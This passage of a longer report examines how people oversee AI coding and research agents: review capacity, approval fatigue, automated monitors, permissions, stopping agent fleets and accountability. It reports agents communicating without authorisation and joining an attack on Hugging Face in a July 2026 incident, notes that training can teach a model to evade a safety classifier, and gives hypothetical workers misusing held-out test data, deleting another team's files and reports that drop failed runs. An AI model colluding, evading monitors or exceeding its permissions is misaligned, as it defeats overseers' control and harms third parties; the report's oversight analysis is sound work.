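| 200 | 5,000 | 833 | 76 |
| 400 | 2,500 | 417 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 167 | 16 |

One person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need nearly two years to read the code. When Bun's agents were writing 1,300 lines a minute, each minute's output would have taken that person more than three hours to review.

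An ordinary company's code is more manageable. In a study by He and colleagues, the average developer changed 5,246 lines a month in early 2025 and 12,505 in April 2026. If the developers shared the reading equally, each would have needed about 13 hours a month in early 2025 and 31 in April 2026. The later figure is about two hours for each day they worked on code, which is a lot of time but possible. OpenAI's engineers, who were each responsible for more than 2,300 new lines a day, would have had to read for almost six hours a day, leaving little time to decide what to build.

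Even a person who reads every line can miss faults like Bun's mistranslated assertion.

### What people check instead

One alternative is to review only a sample. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents in many industries. Some teams have a model rate its confidence in each result. Experts then check the results with low ratings and a random selection of those with high ratings, which can catch errors the model was confident about.

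Sampling is good at revealing common faults. If 5 percent of 1,000 changes are faulty, someone who reads 50 at random has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one faulty change, and can then look for the cause. But if only one of the 1,000 changes contains a serious security hole, the same sample has a 5 percent chance of including it. Sampling therefore suits small mistakes that are easy to repair. Reading every change is safer for code that handles passwords or payments.

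People can also read the plan before an agent starts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out individual actions. The difference suggests that people pay attention to plans, though plans may also contain more mistakes than individual actions do. A plan is short, and it concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than the agent does. But the user can't tell from a plan whether the agent will follow it.

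Tests and demonstrations have similar gaps. The owner of the bookmarking application could read the three tests for her export function in a few minutes, but none of them checks the file for passwords. A video like the ones OpenAI's agents record would show her that the button downloads a file, but it would show whether the file includes another user's bookmarks only if the agent had tested for that.

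Many changes at the company in He and colleagues' study received only an automatic review. The researchers recommend three measures that the company's own target did not cover: setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads.

### Supervising agents as they run

Engineers can also intervene while an agent is working, and Anthropic examined how they do this in a February 2026 study. According to the summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

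The two findings fit together because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while someone who has turned off the requests has to interrupt. The higher interruption rate may reflect a different way of supervising rather than closer attention. Experienced users may also choose harder tasks. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the shift may only mean that people had found the setting they preferred.

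Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching it, and few people would watch closely through the longest turns. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Asking people for approval doesn't guarantee their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

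Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode, in which a model checks each action instead of the user, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had caught. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

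However, the testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also used these results to justify making auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people check an agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

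Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, such as deleting data or sending it outside the company, but it doesn't check whether the code is correct. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25 percent more pull requests, which adds to reviewers' work.

Many companies have instead limited how much their agents do on their own. Pan and colleagues also surveyed teams from July to October 2025. Of the 60 teams that answered a question about how many steps their agents took before a person intervened, 68 percent said at most ten, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 gave their agents a largely fixed sequence of tasks. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that team kept the agent in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

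These limits would be impractical for most programming, where an agent may take more than a hundred steps to fix one bug. But most of the systems in the survey did other work, such as preparing insurance approvals, where a mistake may not be noticed until a patient's treatment is delayed. Software can test code within minutes, so a programming agent can safely take more steps before a person checks the result. Pan and colleagues drew many participants from their own professional networks and warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Agents have also improved since 2025, so the limits may now be looser.

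*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026) counts how often people stepped in when agents changed two financial programs. People intervened an average of 2.9 times per request, out of 7.8 rounds of work. The program that needed more rounds (9.4 against 6.7) had slightly fewer interventions (2.6 against 3). A longer job didn't necessarily take more of people's time, because the agents handled some of the extra rounds themselves.

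### Whether people lose the skill to review

Developers who delegate get less practice at writing code, which may eventually make them worse at judging it. He et al. mention this concern, but their data don't measure skill, and the work they cite for it, by Lüders, Krużycki and Brandt, is a conceptual framework rather than a measurement.

By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-authored work, so most developers were probably writing little code themselves. But the median reviewer was still commenting on as many changes as before, so people at this company had lost more practice at writing code than at careful review.

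Poor reviewing can have causes other than a loss of skill. The testers who approved more dangerous commands late in a session were probably tired or had fallen into a habit, and a break might have helped. Lopopolo, who didn't know that an agent had replaced one of his team's tools, lacked knowledge of his own product. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the lack of understanding that builds up when code grows faster than a team can absorb it. A skilled engineer can catch up by studying the code, given enough time.

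Researchers could measure the loss of skill itself by having developers review changes with planted faults, without AI, and repeating the test with new changes a year later. They would have to randomly assign some developers to delegate most of their coding and others to keep writing it, because people who choose to delegate may already differ from those who don't. New engineers would be especially important to include, because they may never learn to recognise faults if they delegate from the first day. Experienced engineers learned to do so over years of writing and repairing their own code.

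## Supervising agent fleets inside AI laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI use large numbers of agents to develop their next models. Research is harder to check than a software port or a database, because there is often no finished program to compare the result with. If an agent reports that a new training method works, someone has to judge whether the experiment was fair.

### What the laboratories report about themselves

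According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. OpenAI's engineers had found that most people could supervise three to five sessions at once before they lost track. If each person watched five agents, Anthropic would need 6,000 people on duty at all times to supervise the agents on that platform.

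Anthropic also announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The term comes from Epoch AI's scale of automation levels (AL).

| Level | The model's part | The person's part | Share of Anthropic's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | None at AL0, limited help above that | Does most or all of the work | Less than 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task | Directs the model closely | More than 64% |
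| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None | None |

The levels measure the model's share of a task, so a researcher who checks every experiment and one who reads only the conclusions would both count as supervising at AL4. Anthropic worked out the shares from Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI compiled the scale's underlying list of more than sixty research tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and describes it as a first attempt.

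OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, or about 25 hours of agent running time for every eight hours of human work.

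OpenAI had a model classify whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. The share is probably higher for the intern's longest tasks, which would take a person days, because agents needed more steering as tasks became more complex. The figure doesn't show how much each intervention mattered, since answering a small question may count the same as stopping a misconceived experiment.

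According to OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue. This is consistent with agents spending very few of their tokens on high-level planning, but token use is a poor measure of influence. In Cursor's SQLite rebuild, for example, the planners used a small share of the tokens but made the main design decisions.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to some of that evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had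 improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as a research assistant, and found that people remained in control. But it saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

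### Instructions that change on the way down

Before a fleet starts, a person can influence it by writing the specification and setting permissions. A single agent reads that specification directly, but an orchestrator rewrites it for its workers, and any subplanners reword it again.

Suppose a researcher asks a fleet of agents which of two training methods is better, and tells them not to use a certain set of test questions until the choice is final. The orchestrator passes this on as "keep the test questions separate". A subplanner tells its workers to compare the methods "on the available data". One worker uses the test questions to tune one of the methods. This makes that method look better than it is, even though no worker disobeyed its instructions.

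If each rewording of a task preserves a condition 95 percent of the time, the condition survives three rewordings about 86 percent of the time. If twenty workers each received the task through a separate chain of three rewordings, the chance that all twenty got the condition would be less than 5 percent. Real chains share their upper levels, so omissions would cluster, with a whole branch of the work missing the same condition.

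The harness can prevent this by attaching the researcher's original words to every worker's instructions. That is practical for a short list of prohibitions, but the full specification and its history would take up too much of the workers' context windows.

### Permissions for a group

Software enforces permissions, so they are more reliable than instructions. If no worker can open the file of test questions, a carelessly worded instruction from a subplanner cannot lead a worker to read it.

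*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes two kinds of record for each agent. One names the person responsible for the agent. The other is an unforgeable statement of what the agent may do and for how long. In the paper's example, a user called Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission expires automatically.

Such a limit is harder to apply when the agent can start workers. If Alice's agent starts ten workers and each gets a copy of its permission, together they can trade $500,000. The harness would have to make them share a single budget.

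Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. One agent may be allowed to read confidential results and another to send messages outside the company. Neither could leak the results alone, but the first could include them in a handoff that reaches the second. Whoever sets the permissions has to consider everything the group could do, which is much harder to list than what each agent could do.

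### Monitoring a billion decisions

Anthropic relies mainly on software to watch its running agents. An online monitor examines every action on the internal platform before the harness carries it out. In August it blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. A person who spent ten seconds on each decision and worked six hours a day would review 2,160 a day, so reviewing them all by hand would take about 15,000 people.

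An offline monitor examines the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automatic review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the monitor flags one or two cases per thousand. If both figures refer to the same set of transcripts, people look at about one transcript in one to two million. Models select those transcripts, so a fault that both the agents and the monitors miss may never reach a person.

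Anthropic uses three measures to assess its monitoring: coverage (how much of the activity the monitors examine), latency (how soon they examine it) and the escalation rate (how much they pass on for further review). None of the three shows how many harmful actions the monitors miss. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor overlooks most problems.

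In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89 percent of dangerous commands. If agents made a billion decisions, one in a million of them harmful, a monitor that caught harmful decisions at the same rate would miss 110. To find the actual number, testers have to try to get harmful actions past the monitors, as METR did with Anthropic's internal system in March 2026.

Delegation makes monitoring harder because several agents can each carry out part of the same misconduct. In the example of the two training methods, one worker copies a file, another adjusts some settings and a third reports the best score. Each step looks normal, and no worker's record contains the whole mistake. Anthropic had a similar problem when it studied customers' agents, because it could analyse their actions only in isolation. It could reconstruct longer sequences of behaviour for Claude Code, its own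 product, because it can link requests across sessions there.

Anthropic's internal monitoring is also meant to catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. This requires the harness to record which agent started which and what messages they exchanged. Messages that bypass the harness wouldn't be in that record.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with each other without authorisation during a security evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR published an independent investigation the following month.

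OpenAI responded by shutting down the service that provides containers for training, then restoring it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments, tested them for weaknesses and extended its monitoring. Its models must now meet stricter standards of safe behaviour throughout training.

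Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company also changed its practices that summer. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, then added a classifier, a model that labels the agents' activity acceptable or unacceptable. Training can teach a model to evade the classifier, because unacceptable activity that goes undetected may earn a higher reward, so Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid this. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments must wait for human review or a newer version of the classifier.

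Anthropic also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, and it is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls are necessary because fully monitoring one platform doesn't help if someone starts an agent elsewhere.

### Stopping a fleet

When a person stops an orchestrator, its workers may continue unless the harness stops them too. A harness may also replace an agent that a person has stopped. OpenAI's Symphony restarts agents that crash or stall, so if someone shuts down an agent but leaves its task open on the board, Symphony could start a new agent on the task a moment later.

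A reliable stop therefore has to act on the harness, cancelling the task, halting every agent below it, withdrawing their permissions and preventing restarts. It should also leave things in a usable state. If workers have converted half of a shared dataset to a new format, halting them immediately could break every experiment that uses it.

OpenAI's shutdown of the container service affected every agent that depended on it, but also stopped harmless work. A later restriction was narrower. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI limited it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the reduction.

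These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of this computing before the restriction, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI wanted to contain one model, and the restriction may have done that. But restricting one model would do little to slow AI research as a whole, because researchers would find other uses for the computers.

### Reports built from reports

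Most of what a researcher learns about a fleet's work comes from its final report. Suppose an orchestrator has ten subplanners with ten workers each. Every worker uses 50,000 tokens and writes a 1,500-token handoff. Each subplanner condenses its ten handoffs into 1,500 tokens, and the orchestrator condenses the subplanners' reports into a 1,500-token final report for the researcher. That report is 1 percent as long as the workers' handoffs combined, and 0.03 percent as long as the work they describe.

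Much of the detail lost as reports move up to the researcher is unimportant, but important qualifications can be lost too. A worker may write that a training method won seven of ten comparisons and that the other three runs crashed. The subplanner reports that the method won every completed comparison, which is true, and the orchestrator reports only that it won. If the three runs crashed because the method is unstable, the researcher never learns the most important result of the experiment. A reviewer that saw only the final report couldn't find the problem either.

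The orchestrator could link each claim to the run that supports it, as Anthropic's Research system does with citations, so that the researcher can check a few claims against the original output. The harness could also require agents to pass certain facts, such as failed runs and excluded data, upwards unchanged. Cursor's workers already report concerns and departures from the task, but their planner decides what to do with those reports.

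### Auditing the work later

If a problem emerges weeks later, an auditor has to reconstruct what happened. The record of the session may be enough for one agent, but for a fleet the auditor also needs to know who started each agent, the exact instructions it received, what it had permission to do and which versions of the files it saw. Without links between the records, the auditor might find the worker that used the test questions but not the subplanner whose wording led it to do so.

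Audits by outsiders also depend on what the company lets them publish. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and say which important evidence it had to leave out, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

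Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. That is still better than relying on the company alone, particularly since METR took a less reassuring view of the early-warning threshold than the company did.

### Whether a hierarchy helps people oversee agents

An agent that works alone for hours may make its most important decisions in the middle of a long context, where nobody looks and compaction may later remove them. An orchestrator has to write out its plan to delegate it, so each task has instructions and a handoff that a person can read without studying the code. Workers can also have much narrower permissions than one agent that does everything.

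A hierarchy also reduces the number of channels to watch. If 100 agents can all write to each other, there are 4,950 possible pairs, but if each agent reports only to the one that started it, there are 99 connections. But agents may still find ways to communicate that their designers didn't intend, as the July incident shows.

A hierarchy of agents loses detail at every level and soon produces more written records than anyone can read. It also lets a few people start far more work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes one future that Anthropic considers, in which companies of 100 people do the work of organisations with 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for as much work as a thousand people do now.

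For a fixed amount of work, a hierarchy probably makes supervision easier, provided that the harness enforces the boundaries and keeps the records connected. But laboratories build hierarchies to get more done, and the extra work may cancel that gain. At OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per person, a researcher could still follow each agent in some detail. Anthropic can hardly rely on researchers doing this with 30,000 agents at once.

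### Who answers for a worker's mistake

Suppose a researcher asks only for an experiment, and a worker deletes another team's training data to free disk space. The orchestrator had told the worker to make room for the results, the team that maintains the harness had given all workers permission to delete files, and the monitor did not block the command. Each person involved can plausibly blame someone else.

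*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks, transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, and set clear roles and boundaries. The worker in this example certainly had the authority to delete the data, but it is much less clear what it would mean for the worker to be accountable.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains the difficulty of supervising agents by comparing an agent with a human scientist. The scientist is more careful because she knows a mistake can affect her own future. When an agent makes a mistake, people may respond by changing its permissions, for instance, but this doesn't change the process that chose the action. Developers could train a later model to avoid such mistakes, but that wouldn't have made the original agent more careful. Labs therefore can't rely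 on fear of consequences to replace permissions and monitoring for agents, as they partly can for people.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegation from activation. In traditional delegation, someone accepts a task and takes responsibility for it. Pressing a button that starts a factory is closer to activation, because no one accepts a task. The paper also cites Chan and colleagues' view that a person who delegates to an AI system remains responsible for what it does, even when it pursues the goal autonomously. If so, the researcher is responsible for the deleted data even though they never saw the instruction that led to the deletion.

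That answer is clear, but it holds the researcher responsible for something she could hardly have prevented. The harness team could have prevented it by limiting the workers to their own files. A company could instead divide responsibility in advance by what each person controls. The researcher would answer for the specification, the harness team for permissions, and the monitoring team for what the monitor lets through. One named person would also need the power to stop the whole run. A record like Alice's would identify that person, but it wouldn't give her time to supervise hundreds of agents.

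Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts some of these duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. They must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

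These duties were to begin in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

AI research isn't on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 probably won't apply to the laboratories' own research agents. It would apply to a fleet that screens job applicants. A stop button that halted only the orchestrator would presumably not satisfy Article 14, because the worker agents could keep rejecting applicants.
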